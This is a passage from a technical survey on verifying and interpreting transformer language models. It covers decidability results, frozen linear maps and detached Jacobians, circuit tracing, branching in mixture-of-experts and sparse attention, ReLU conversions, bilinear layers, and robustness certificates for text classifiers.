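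Sälzer and colleagues build an encoder that checks a proposed solution, written as a sequence of tiles, in four layers:

1. The first two layers work out each tile's row and column from its position in the sequence.
2. The third layer compares each tile with the next one in its row and with the one in the same column of the following row. If a row has k tiles, the second of these is k positions later in the sequence.
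3. The fourth layer checks whether any comparison failed.

The encoder accepts some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so an algorithm that decides whether an encoder accepts any input would also decide whether the puzzle has a solution. The result still holds if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input length. But it depends on hard attention, and Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether it also holds for softmax in exact arithmetic.

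Limiting the input length or the number of bits makes the problem decidable:

| Setting | Difficulty of finding an accepted input |
|---|---|
| Any length, exact or logarithmic precision | Undecidable |
| Length at most n, with n written in unary | NP-complete |
| Length at most n, with n written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Any length, fixed number of bits, repeating position encodings | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
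| Any length, fixed number of bits, any position encodings | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP for certificates that may be exponentially long. How we write the length limit n matters because complexity theory measures time against the length of the problem's description. A limit of one million takes a million symbols in unary but only 20 digits in binary, though the accepted input may have a million tokens either way.

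If the encoder computes with a fixed number of bits and accepts a sufficiently long input, some stretch of that input can be removed without changing the result, because the rounded attention calculations give the same values. When position encodings repeat, the length of this stretch can be a multiple of their period, so that later tokens keep the same encodings. Repeating the removal shortens the input until its length is at most exponential in the size of the encoder, which leaves finitely many inputs to check. This argument covers both softmax and hard attention.

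Language models in use have a fixed number of bits and a maximum prompt length, so exact verification is decidable for them. The obstacle is computing time, and for some of these problems it is unavoidable. NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas NP-complete problems might have one, because no one has proved that P differs from NP.

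## What does fixing the gates and attention weights for one input tell us?

Interpretability researchers often ask how a model got a particular output from a particular prompt, which is a narrower question than verifiers ask. For that question, a transformer has something close to a path. We run the model once on the prompt, record the value of every gate, attention weight and normalisation divisor, and treat those values as constants. Only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers remain, so the output is a linear function of the token vectors, plus a constant if the model has biases. This function is the frozen linear map.

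The GELU network that approximates the larger of two inputs gives a small example. At (3, 1) the first unit's gate is Φ(2), or about 0.977, and freezing all three gates leaves

$$0.977\,x_1 + 0.023\,x_2.$$

At (3, 1) the frozen map equals the network's output, 2.95. At (1, 3) it gives 1.05, although the network again returns 2.95. The ReLU network's formula at (3, 1), which is x₁, also fails at (1, 3), but unlike the frozen map it has a path condition, x₁ ≥ x₂ > 0, that rules out that input in advance.

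### Running the model twice

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes fixing the attention weights in small transformers made only of attention layers. A first run on an input records each head's attention weights, and a second run reuses them instead of computing new ones. In the second run, the next-token scores are a linear function of the input tokens.

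This separates the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, from the value and output matrices, which determine what it copies from there. In a one-layer model, copying a given token has the same effect in every prompt, apart from the size of the attention weight. Elhage and colleagues could therefore predict some mistakes from the weight matrices alone. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They often found such errors in trained heads. The prediction covers many prompts because it relies on weight matrices that are the same for every prompt, whereas frozen attention weights come from a single prompt.

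### The detached Jacobian

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, extended the method to complete language models. Each nonlinear part multiplies something that depends on the input by something linear in the input, so it is enough to freeze the first factor:

| Part | Held fixed | Still varies |
|---|---|---|
| GELU or SiLU unit | gate g(z) | z |
| SwiGLU layer | SiLU(W_gate x) | W_up x |
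| Attention | attention weights | values |
| RMSNorm | divisor | the vector it divides |

The Jacobian of a function is the matrix of its partial derivatives. Golden instructed the software that computes derivatives to treat the frozen factors as constants, which changes the derivatives but not the output. The result, the detached Jacobian, has one matrix Jᵢ⁺ for each token. If x* is the prompt's list of token vectors and y* is the final vector, from which the model computes its next-token scores, then

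$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^+(x^*)\,x_i^*.$$

In Llama 3.2 3B each matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, and computing all of them for an eight-token prompt took about ten seconds.

Golden tested several model families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, up to a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B. The relative reconstruction error was around 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic. A revised version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025), reports errors below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic for models up to Qwen 3 14B. The error shrinks as precision rises, as expected if rounding is its only cause.

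This accuracy confirms that the algebra and the code are right, but it is not evidence that language models are close to linear, because the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps any nonzero input x exactly to any output y. The detached Jacobian is more informative than that matrix because it comes from the model's own weights and reproduces the output of every layer. The revised paper replaces "locally linear" with "pointwise linear", which is more accurate.

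Golden also found that the matrices have a simple structure. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into separate channels, each of which reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output with some strength S. The stable rank,

$$R = \frac{\sum_i S_i^2}{S_{\max}^2},$$

measures how many channels matter. Strengths of 10, 1 and 1, for example, give 1.02. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, so a single channel dominated. The channels often had a recognisable meaning. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most", the strongest channels read directions close to "bridge" and "Marin" and wrote directions close to "most" and "first".

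Golden concludes that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. The measurements support this only for individual prompts, because each prompt has its own matrices. A model could use a different set of a few directions for each prompt, and many in total. In Llama, the first token is a start marker that is the same for every prompt, so the low rank of its matrix is weak evidence about how the model handles words.

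### The frozen line and the tangent

A single SiLU unit shows what freezing leaves out. At x = 1 the gate is σ(1) = 0.731, so the frozen line is 0.731x. The true slope follows from the product rule:

$$\sigma(x) + x\,\sigma(x)\bigl(1-\sigma(x)\bigr) = 0.731 + 0.197 = 0.928.$$

The second term is the effect of the gate opening further as x increases, and freezing the gate removes it. The tangent line, which has the true slope, is 0.928x − 0.197.

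| x | SiLU(x) | Frozen line | Tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.197 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1.1 | 0.825 | 0.804 | 0.824 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.462 | 1.659 |

At x = 1.1, the frozen line is off by 0.021 and the tangent by 0.0015. Making the step ten times smaller divides the frozen line's error by about ten and the tangent's by about a hundred. For a ReLU unit at x = 1, the two lines are the same and are exact for every positive x.

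The frozen line can even slope in the opposite direction to SiLU. At x = −2 its slope is 0.119, but SiLU's slope is −0.091. Raising x to −1.9 lowers SiLU from −0.238 to −0.247, while the frozen line rises to −0.226.

The frozen line always passes through the origin, and its slope is the average slope of SiLU between 0 and x. It is therefore suited to dividing an output among its inputs, while the tangent is better for estimating how the output would change if the inputs changed slightly.

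Golden reports that the ordinary Jacobian fails to reconstruct the output, but the test multiplies the Jacobian by the input and leaves out the tangent's constant. For SiLU at x = 1, this gives 0.928 instead of 0.731. With the constant included, the tangent is exact at the prompt, just as the map with fixed gates and attention weights is, and it is a better approximation than that map nearby.

The difference can be much larger in other parts of a transformer. RMSNorm gives (3, 4) and (6, 8) practically the same output, but if the divisor is frozen at its value for (3, 4), the output for (6, 8) is twice as large as it should be. In the earlier attention example with tokens 10, −10 and 0, the last token's output changes 67 times as fast as the token itself. With frozen attention weights, it changes only a third as fast as the token, because the weights can't shift towards a distant token.

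Linear models can predict changes well if researchers build them to do so. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) describes a 32-dimensional linear model that almost perfectly reproduces how sensitive GPT-2-large's output is to vectors added at each layer. The linear model does this within a given context, so it too is a local description.

Golden warns that the detached Jacobian is very different even a short distance away, but argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are isolated token vectors. That is a fair reply for explaining one prompt, but it does not help with others, because changing even one word moves the input to another isolated point, where the same detached Jacobian is not guaranteed to hold.

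### The other meaning of "path"

Interpretability researchers also use "path" for a route through a model's components, such as from a token's vector through a head in layer 2 and a head in layer 5 to the output. Elhage and colleagues find these routes by multiplying out the layers. With frozen attention, a layer with a single head A adds the head's output to its input, so it acts as I + A, where I leaves the input unchanged. A second layer with head B then gives

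$$(I+B)(I+A) = I + A + B + BA.$$

The four terms correspond to four routes: bypassing both heads, through A alone, through B alone, and through A and then B. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it has 13¹² (about 23 trillion) routes even without counting those through the feed-forward networks.

An input to a ReLU network takes only one execution path, but the output is the sum of the contributions from all routes through the network. In the ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs, the input (3, 1) takes the execution path (on, on, off). Here, x₁ contributes 3 through the first unit, and x₂ contributes −1 through the first unit and 1 through the second. The third unit is off, so the route through it contributes nothing, and the output is 3 − 1 + 1 = 3.

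Path patching tests how important a route is. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, replaces the values that travel along one route in the first run with those from the second, and measures the change in the output. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) describes a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph with a distinct function. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) looks for the subgraph of a given size that best approximates a model's output, and finds that a small one, mostly from early layers, can reproduce the top of the model's next-token distribution. Dropping the other routes gives only an approximation of the output, whereas ignoring the execution paths that an input does not take through a ReLU network leaves the output for that input unchanged.

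### Frozen attention in circuit tracing

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied frozen attention to Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku and to a small 18-layer model. They first trained a substitute for the feed-forward networks, with up to 30 million units called features. At most a few hundred features are active on a typical token, and many respond to a recognisable concept. For each prompt, they then froze the attention weights and normalisation divisors and added constants to correct the substitute's errors. The resulting "local replacement model" matches the original's output exactly on that prompt.

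The computation can be drawn as a graph of connected features. The strength of a connection is the first feature's activity multiplied by the rate at which that activity affects the second feature's input, with all frozen quantities held constant. The strengths of all connections into a feature add up to its input, so each feature's activity can be broken down completely into linear contributions.

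Each feature returns its input above a threshold and zero below it, so the local replacement model is piecewise affine. It has the usual kind of path conditions, which require each feature to stay on or stay off as it was for the original input. These conditions describe only the replacement model, because attention weights and divisors in the real model can change long before any feature crosses its threshold.

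Ameisen and colleagues measured how much this matters by making the same small changes inside both models. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Over later layers, the mismatch in direction grew gradually and the mismatch in size grew dramatically. They suspect that the missing normalisation divisors are the cause, which fits the RMSNorm example above, where the frozen version doubles an output that should stay the same.

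The graphs still led to successful predictions. For "36+59=", the graph showed one group of features handling the last digit and another handling the approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed. But they kept the attention weights at their original values, so these experiments do not show how attention would have responded.

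### Why did the model attend there?

When a model multiplies two quantities, freezing one attributes the whole product to the other. For example, if the output is x₁x₂ and the input is (2, 3), freezing x₁ gives 2x₂, which attributes the whole output of 6 to x₂, while freezing x₂ gives 3x₁, which attributes it all to x₁. Both expressions equal 6 at this input. Similarly, freezing attention weights attributes the output to the values and leaves out the queries and keys that produced the weights.

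Sometimes we want to know why the model attended to a particular word, which depends on the queries and keys. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless". Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows the model copying the letter B, but not how it picked out 1945 as the right answer.

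*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) partly solved this problem. An attention score is a dot product, so if the query and key are each a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. In the first example, the relevant heads matched features for the name of an aunt or uncle at both positions. Removing these features from the keys of 3% to 10% of heads made the model guess common names for aunts instead of "Sally". In the second example, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on 1945.

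They also noticed that when they froze the attention of all other heads, they could get the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending. Freezing hides this response, so it can make a head look more important than it is.

The method explains scores rather than attention weights, which also depend on the scores at other positions. In the earlier example with scores of 3, 7 and 4, raising the third score to 9 leaves the second score at 7 but cuts the second position's weight from 0.936 to 0.12. Kamath and colleagues can examine the other positions by hand but have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered. To track individual heads, they also had to give up the linear treatment of feed-forward networks, which may make their explanations more specific to one prompt.

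*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) identifies the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another. The method needs only one run of the model, with no replacement model or patching. The circuits it finds are specific to a prompt.

### From one prompt to others

A frozen map supports claims such as "on this prompt, most of the score for 'Sally' came from the earlier 'Sally' through these heads". A claim that the model always works this way, or never produces a certain output, needs evidence from other prompts.

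In a small enough domain, researchers can check every input. Ameisen and colleagues examined the features for addition on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. For ordinary text, they tried to read general connections between features directly from the weights of the substitute network. But many of the strongest connections joined features that are never active together, so those connections had no effect in practice. Filtering them out required data on which features occur together, so the result again depended on a sample of text.

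The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can matter as much as active ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question may require knowing what kept these features off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A ReLU path condition includes this information because it has an inequality for every inactive unit.

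Even for a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues call their circuits "only a partial description of the model's computation". One reason is that the constants that correct the substitute's errors are themselves unexplained, and on unusual text they can dominate the graph. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled-spelling request for malware, almost everything the graph showed on the scrambled words was error correction, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

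## Which parts of a language model really branch, and can more be made to?

Softmax, smooth gates and normalisation vary continuously, so no path condition defines where a frozen linear map applies. But many current language models also contain steps that switch abruptly, and each of these has a path condition. These steps select a few sub-networks to run, a limited set of earlier tokens to attend to, and one token to output next.

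### Choosing experts

Many large models replace the feed-forward network in a block with a mixture of experts, a set of feed-forward networks of which only a few process each token. A small linear layer, the router, scores the experts, and the k with the highest scores run. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with 314 billion parameters whose expert layers each contain 384 routed experts and run eight per token, so each token uses about 13 billion parameters.

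Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, write out the path condition. If S is the set of chosen experts and zᵢ(x) is the router's score for expert i, then

$$z_i(x) > z_j(x)\quad\text{for every } i \text{ in } S \text{ and every } j \text{ outside } S.$$

The router's scores are affine in its input, so the inputs that select the same experts form a polyhedron. With eight experts chosen out of 384, each polyhedron is defined by 3,008 inequalities, and there are about 10¹⁶ possible sets of experts for each token in each layer.

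Within a polyhedron, the layer adds up the chosen experts' outputs, each multiplied by a softmax weight computed from the scores. *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* (2026) points out that softmax does not move the boundaries, just as in attention. But the weights vary smoothly inside each polyhedron, and most experts contain smooth units, so the layer is not affine there.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two experts and runs one expert at a time. The router's scores are x₁ and x₂, and the experts compute 2x₁ and −x₂. If the layer applies softmax to both scores before it discards the lower one, its output is

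$$f = \begin{cases} 2x_1\,\sigma(x_1-x_2) & \text{if } x_1 > x_2,\\ -x_2\,\sigma(x_2-x_1) & \text{if } x_2 > x_1.\end{cases}$$

At (3, 1) the first expert runs with a weight of 0.881, and the output is 5.28. Both experts are linear, but the output is not an affine function of the input whichever one runs, because the weight also depends on the input. Some models apply softmax only to the scores of the experts they keep. If such a model keeps one expert, the weight is always 1 and the output in this example is exactly 2x₁ or −x₂. The weights vary with the input again when it keeps two or more.

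The output also jumps at the boundary, as it does with hard attention. Near (2, 2), it is close to 2 on one side and −1 on the other. A proof about a routed model therefore has to check both sides of every boundary that the allowed inputs can cross. *ReMoE* (2024) removes the jump by running every expert whose score is positive and multiplying its output by that score, so an expert's contribution shrinks to zero before it switches off. Tran Huu and colleagues instead blend in extra experts near a boundary.

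Small changes to a prompt often cross these boundaries. In *CertMoE*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) perturbed sentences from film reviews and found that more than half of the tokens went to a different set of experts in two open models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE. They treat each set of experts as an execution path and argue that a guarantee must cover every path the allowed inputs can take.

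The router's boundaries are flat only in terms of its own input. As with a ReLU unit, normalisation just before the router does not bend them if the router has no bias. The attention layer before the router bends them, so they are curved in terms of the original token vectors, even in the first block.

### Choosing which tokens to attend to

Ordinary attention gives every earlier token some weight. Several models from 2025 and 2026 first select a limited number of tokens and apply softmax only to those. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how its developers added this step to an existing model by continuing its training. Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-layer Indexer*, explain that DeepSeek-V3.2 and the GLM-5 family share the design. Before attention, a small component called the lightning indexer scores each earlier token n for the current token t:

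$$I_{t,n} = \sum_h w_{t,h}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,h}\cdot k_{n,h}).$$

The indexer has its own queries q and keys k, separate from the attention layer's. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

The path condition is that every selected token outscores every unselected token. These inequalities are not linear in the layer's input, because the query, the key and the weight w all depend on that input, which makes the score piecewise cubic. The score also branches, since it applies a ReLU for each indexer head and earlier token. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 64 indexer heads, so with 128,000 earlier tokens each layer evaluates about eight million ReLUs to make one selection, out of more than 10⁴⁵⁰⁰ possible selections. If the prompt has at most 2,048 tokens, the layer keeps all of them, so only one selection is possible.

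Once the selection is fixed, the layer is ordinary softmax attention over fewer tokens, so it still has no affine pieces. As with experts, the output can jump when one token replaces another, but the jump is small if both tokens have little weight.

Other models select groups of tokens. *Millie 2* (2026) describes Qwen Sparse Attention as selecting 512 blocks of four tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) first compresses several tokens into one entry and then selects among the entries. Developers are also reducing the number of separate selections to save time. Measurements by Dilbaz and colleagues imply that neighbouring layers share about 59% of their selected tokens in DeepSeek-V3.2 and 41% in GLM-5. In GLM-5.2, four layers share one selection, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also reuses selections across layers. Sharing selections also leaves fewer branches to analyze.

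### Choosing the next token

At the end of each pass, the model multiplies its final vector y by an output matrix to get one score per token in the vocabulary. If it always writes the token with the highest score, the path condition for token a is

$$(u_a-u_b)\cdot y > 0\quad\text{for every other token } b,$$

where uₐ is the row of the output matrix for token a. This is linear in y, but y is the result of the whole transformer, so the condition is far from linear in the prompt's vectors.

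Most chat systems choose the next token at random according to the softmax probabilities. The program can do this by drawing a number r between 0 and 1, adding up the probabilities in a fixed order, and choosing the token at which the total first exceeds r. For a given r the choice is again a branch, but its condition contains exponentials.

The chosen token then becomes part of the input for the next pass. Text generation is therefore a loop that ends when the model produces an end marker, so its stopping condition depends on the data. Loops of this kind cause path explosion in symbolic execution. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, ten generated tokens allow about 10⁵¹ paths. The entire transformer runs between one choice and the next.

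### Putting ReLU back

Developers could add many more branches by using ReLU in the feed-forward layers. *Prox* (2026) notes that SwiGLU is still the most widely used gated design, but several groups have converted trained models to ReLU. They did this to make the models faster, since a program can skip the weights of any unit whose output is zero.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, replaced the activation function in Falcon 7B and Llama 7B with ReLU and trained each model on 30 billion more tokens. Accuracy recovered quickly, though not completely. The distribution of pre-activations hardly changed during this training, so the share of inactive units depended mainly on the original model. Llama ended with a far smaller share than Falcon.

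Song, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ProSparse*, raised that share in Llama 2 by penalizing the size of the units' outputs and gradually increasing the penalty. As a last step, they set outputs below a small positive threshold to zero, which makes each unit's output jump at the threshold. SwiGLU multiplies two numbers, and earlier conversions applied ReLU to only one of them. Song, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Turbo Sparse*, applied it to both, a design they call dReLU.

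| Model | Extra training, tokens | Average score before | Average score after | Inactive units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 30 billion | 66.8 | 65.2 | 94% |
| Llama 7B | 30 billion | 68.4 | 67.1 | 62% |
| Llama 2 7B, ProSparse | 89 billion | 38.0 | 38.5 | 89% |
| Mistral 7B, dReLU | 150 billion | 61.6 | 63.7 | 90% |
| Mixtral 47B, dReLU | 150 billion | 69.3 | 71.8 | 85% |

The three papers used different tests, so the scores are comparable only within a row. The improvements in the last three rows probably come from the extra training data, which included instructions or mathematics, rather than from ReLU. For example, Mistral's score on a test of school mathematics rose from 40 to 51. Without that test, its average stayed at about 66.

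Training from scratch gives a fairer comparison. Mirzadeh and colleagues found little difference between ReLU, GELU and SiLU in models with 1.3 billion parameters. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) combined ReLU with a mild penalty, which left over 99% of units inactive. Their model with two billion parameters averaged 48.8% on seven tasks, compared with 49.1% for a non-sparse model. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that switching from SiLU to ReLU late in training causes a brief spike in the loss but gives a better model than using ReLU throughout.

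At least one family of production models, Nvidia's Nemotron, already has such branches. It uses squared ReLU, which returns z² for positive z and zero otherwise. *BitSparse* (2026) measured 93% zeros in Nemotron-H-8B. However, *Training nGPT* (2026) compared squared ReLU with SwiGLU in a related architecture and found that SwiGLU's advantage grew with scale, to about 1% of the training loss. It estimates that this advantage is equivalent to 15% to 20% of training time, even after allowing for SwiGLU's slower computation. This gives developers a substantial reason to avoid ReLU.

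Even when most units are inactive, the number of possible paths can be unmanageable. In Cetin and colleagues' model with 1.5 billion parameters, fewer than 30 of the 5,632 units in a layer are active for an average token. There are about 10⁸⁰ ways to choose 30 units, which is still far fewer than the 10¹⁶⁹⁵ on/off patterns that the layer allows in principle. Verification also depends on how many units could switch within the range of inputs being checked. The share of inactive units doesn't measure this, because an inactive unit may be just below its threshold.

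### Changing attention and normalisation

All of these converted models kept softmax attention. Replacing softmax with ReLU or sparsemax would add branches to attention too. *Attention is a smoothed cubic spline* cites experiments in which ReLU attention performed about as well as softmax attention.

Sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero, with τ chosen so that the weights add up to 1. For scores of 1, 0.6 and −0.5, τ is 0.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. As long as the same tokens keep positive weights, each weight is an affine function of the scores.

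Liao and colleagues chose sparsemax so that a mixed-integer quadratic solver could verify their lane-departure model exactly. The sparsemax model classified 98.3% of cases correctly with one layer and 98.5% with two, about the same as the softmax model's 98.0% and 98.6%. Both versions used a simplified normalisation that subtracts the mean without dividing. The verified model had only about 1,600 units, but the solver still needed about 2,500 on/off variables.

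Exact verification allowed a comparison between the transformers and ReLU networks of similar size, which were slightly less accurate. In 100 test cases for each kind of network, with inputs allowed to change by a total of 0.01, the ReLU networks' answers stayed the same in all 100 cases and the transformers' in only 69. If the method had given only bounds, this difference might have come from looser bounds on the transformers.

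Interpretability researchers have removed normalisation from larger models. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) did so for the smallest GPT-2 by training it on 500 million tokens, which took two GPU-hours. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2. Removing all the normalisation layers at once makes training unstable, so researchers remove them one at a time. A small loss in performance remained, and longer training didn't reduce it. According to the 2024 paper, leading models will probably keep normalisation.

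*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) obtained similar results while keeping the normalisation before the output matrix. If this last normalisation is RMSNorm and no constant is added after the division, it divides all the next-token scores by the same positive number, which doesn't change which token scores highest. GPT-2's version adds a learned constant after dividing, which can bend the boundary between inputs where one token scores higher and inputs where another does.

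### Which properties come back

The ReLU path analogy relied on three properties: finitely many patterns, an affine function on each, and flat boundaries between them. The table below shows which of these properties each altered layer has when treated separately, as a function of its own input.

| Change | Finitely many patterns | Function on each | Boundaries | Nonlinearity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
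| ReLU for GELU, no second branch to multiply (Falcon) | yes | affine | flat | none |
| ReLU for SiLU in a gated layer, or dReLU | yes | quadratic | flat | product of the two branches |
| ReLU or sparsemax for softmax | yes | cubic | curved | products of queries, keys and values |
| Fixed affine map for normalisation | yes, one | affine | none | none |

Only the first and last changes make a layer fully compatible with path analysis, and neither makes a whole model compatible. The converted Falcon still has softmax and normalisation, so the whole model has no linear regions. Its ReLU units could still help a verifier. In the earlier tests on vision transformers with softmax attention, cutting at ReLU units accounted for nearly all the improvement from branch and bound.

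A model with every change in the table would consist of finitely many polynomial pieces, but their degree would still grow with depth because of the products in attention. Hard attention would avoid this growth in a model without gated layers. Once the tokens that attention selects and the active units are fixed, every layer is affine in the original input, so each attention score is quadratic at any depth. The boundaries between pieces would still be curved, and the output would jump where two tokens tie for the highest score.

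### Doing without branches

Another option is to remove the activation function from a gated layer and keep only the product. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) writes this bilinear layer as

$$g(x) = (Wx)\odot(Vx).$$

A bilinear MLP layer has no branches, so every input takes the same path. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) reports that such layers perform competitively with standard ones.

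After the output weights, each output is a sum of products of two linear functions, which we can write as xᵀBx for a symmetric matrix B. The eigenvectors eⱼ of B and its eigenvalues λⱼ turn this into a sum of squares:

$$x^{\mathsf T}Bx = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(e_j\cdot x)^2.$$

Each term measures how far the input points along one direction, and its eigenvalue gives the strength and sign of the effect. For the output x₁x₂, the eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the formula reduces to the earlier identity that writes a product as a difference of two squares.

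Pearce and colleagues found that a few eigenvectors often describe most of what an output does in image classifiers and language models, and that many of these eigenvectors are interpretable. The decomposition comes from the weights alone, so unlike a frozen linear map, it holds for every input to the layer.

The eigenvalues can also be used in proofs. If the input vector has length at most r and the largest eigenvalue λ is positive, the output can't exceed λr², and some input reaches this limit. RMSNorm limits the length to r = 64 for vectors of 4,096 entries, if the learned scaling factors are included in the weights. One eigenvalue calculation therefore bounds the output for every prompt, without any branching.

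The method is much less useful when each coordinate has its own range, because maximising a quadratic function over a box is NP-hard in general. It also doesn't extend easily to deeper networks, because two bilinear layers in a row give a polynomial of degree four. The eigenvectors of a single matrix are then no longer enough, and maximising such polynomials is NP-hard even over a sphere. For its whole computation to be polynomial, a transformer with bilinear layers would also need a polynomial substitute for softmax.

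## What has been proved about language models by these methods?

Most formal proofs about language models so far concern small classifiers that label a review as positive or negative. A typical proof shows that the label stays the same for every input in some set around one review. The proof's relevance to real text depends on which sentences the set contains.

### Word vectors and synonyms

A prompt is a list of tokens from a finite vocabulary, but bound propagation works on continuous sets. Verifiers usually create such a set by letting a word's vector move anywhere within a distance ε of its original position. Liu and colleagues move one word's vector at a time and measure distance by adding up the changes in its coordinates. They note that such a certificate covers any synonym swap within that distance.

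Suppose word vectors have only two entries, with "good" at (0, 0), "great" at (0, 0.2) and "fine" at (0.3, 0). A certified distance of 0.25 around "good" covers replacing it with "great" but not with "fine". The certified set also contains many vectors that belong to no word, so a verifier can fail because of an input that no sentence produces. The set may also contain words with the opposite meaning. If "bad" were at (−0.1, −0.1), the certificate would prove that the classifier gives "a good film" and "a bad film" the same label.

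Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, fit the set more closely to the synonyms by taking the convex hull of each token's synonym vectors. In this example, the hull is the triangle with corners at "good", "great" and "fine". It leaves out "bad" but still contains points between words. Each token can vary within its own hull independently of the others, so if ten words have five options each, one proof covers all 9.8 million resulting sentences.

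Both kinds of set keep the number of tokens fixed, so they leave out insertions, deletions, most paraphrases, and synonyms that the tokenizer splits into two tokens instead of one.

Generated text is even harder to certify because each output token becomes part of the next input, so a certificate for one step does not cover a whole answer. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) adds that the usual requirement of an unchanged output is too strict for text. If the original answer begins with "You", any other first word counts as a failure, even if it is harmless. The paper therefore separates stability, where the output stays the same, from validity, where the output avoids specified harmful content.

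Some useful properties are easy to state formally. Sälzer and colleagues give the example of a model that should accept a text only if a permitted value directly follows every key. Honesty depends on how an answer relates to what the model treats as true, and nobody can yet write that relation as inequalities between the numbers the model computes. One could train a second network to score honesty and prove that the score stays high, but any mistakes in the second network's scoring would carry over to the proof.

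### How large the certified models are

In 2021 Gregory Bonaert and colleagues introduced DeepT, a verifier that encloses a transformer's possible values in zonotopes, shapes formed by adding line segments together. Unlike a box, a zonotope can represent that two values depend on the same input. They used DeepT to certify the robustness of sentiment classifiers, including to synonym swaps. Ladner and Althoff report that enclosures of this kind often become too loose as they pass through the layers of a full language model.

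The newest such certificates for transformers come from Liu and colleagues, whose tighter planes for products increased the certified distances. Their largest classifier is still far from a current language model:

| | Six-layer classifier | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 6 | 32 |
| Vector length | 512 | 4,096 |
| Feed-forward units per block | 512 | 14,336 |
| Activation | ReLU | SwiGLU |
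| Normalisation | subtracts the mean, no division | RMSNorm, with division |
| Output | two labels | scores for about 128,000 tokens |

These sizes imply about 9 million weights for the classifier and about 7 billion for Llama 3 8B, excluding the word vectors and the output layer. Llama 3 8B is far smaller than models such as Motif 3. Liu and colleagues also certified TinyBERT, a compact model that people use in practice. Its vectors have length 312, and it also uses ReLU.

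The simplifications matter as much as the size, because they remove smooth gates, the SwiGLU product and the division in normalisation, all of which make verification harder. The simplified classifiers are still reasonably accurate, at 82% to 83% on film reviews and about 91% on Yelp reviews, but a proof about these classifiers does not apply to a model with the standard parts.

Certificates also weaken when several words change. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) reports that methods based on interval bounds work for up to two substitutions and degrade significantly beyond that. Its own method trains a model so that a bound on the change in its output stays small.

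*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) shows how little we can learn from a loose certificate. It studies text classifiers built on Mamba, an architecture that replaces attention with a state updated at each token. The share of documents that a verifier certifies is a lower limit on accuracy under attack, and the share still classified correctly after an actual attack is an upper limit. For an ordinarily trained Mamba, interval bounds certified 0% of documents and about 50% were still classified correctly after attack, so the true accuracy could be anywhere between those figures.

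Training for certifiability can narrow this gap, but it can also produce a trivial result. In two training runs of another recurrent model, the model learned to give every document the same label. Changing the input could not change the label, so the certified share equalled the ordinary accuracy.

### Proofs about single layers of GPT-2

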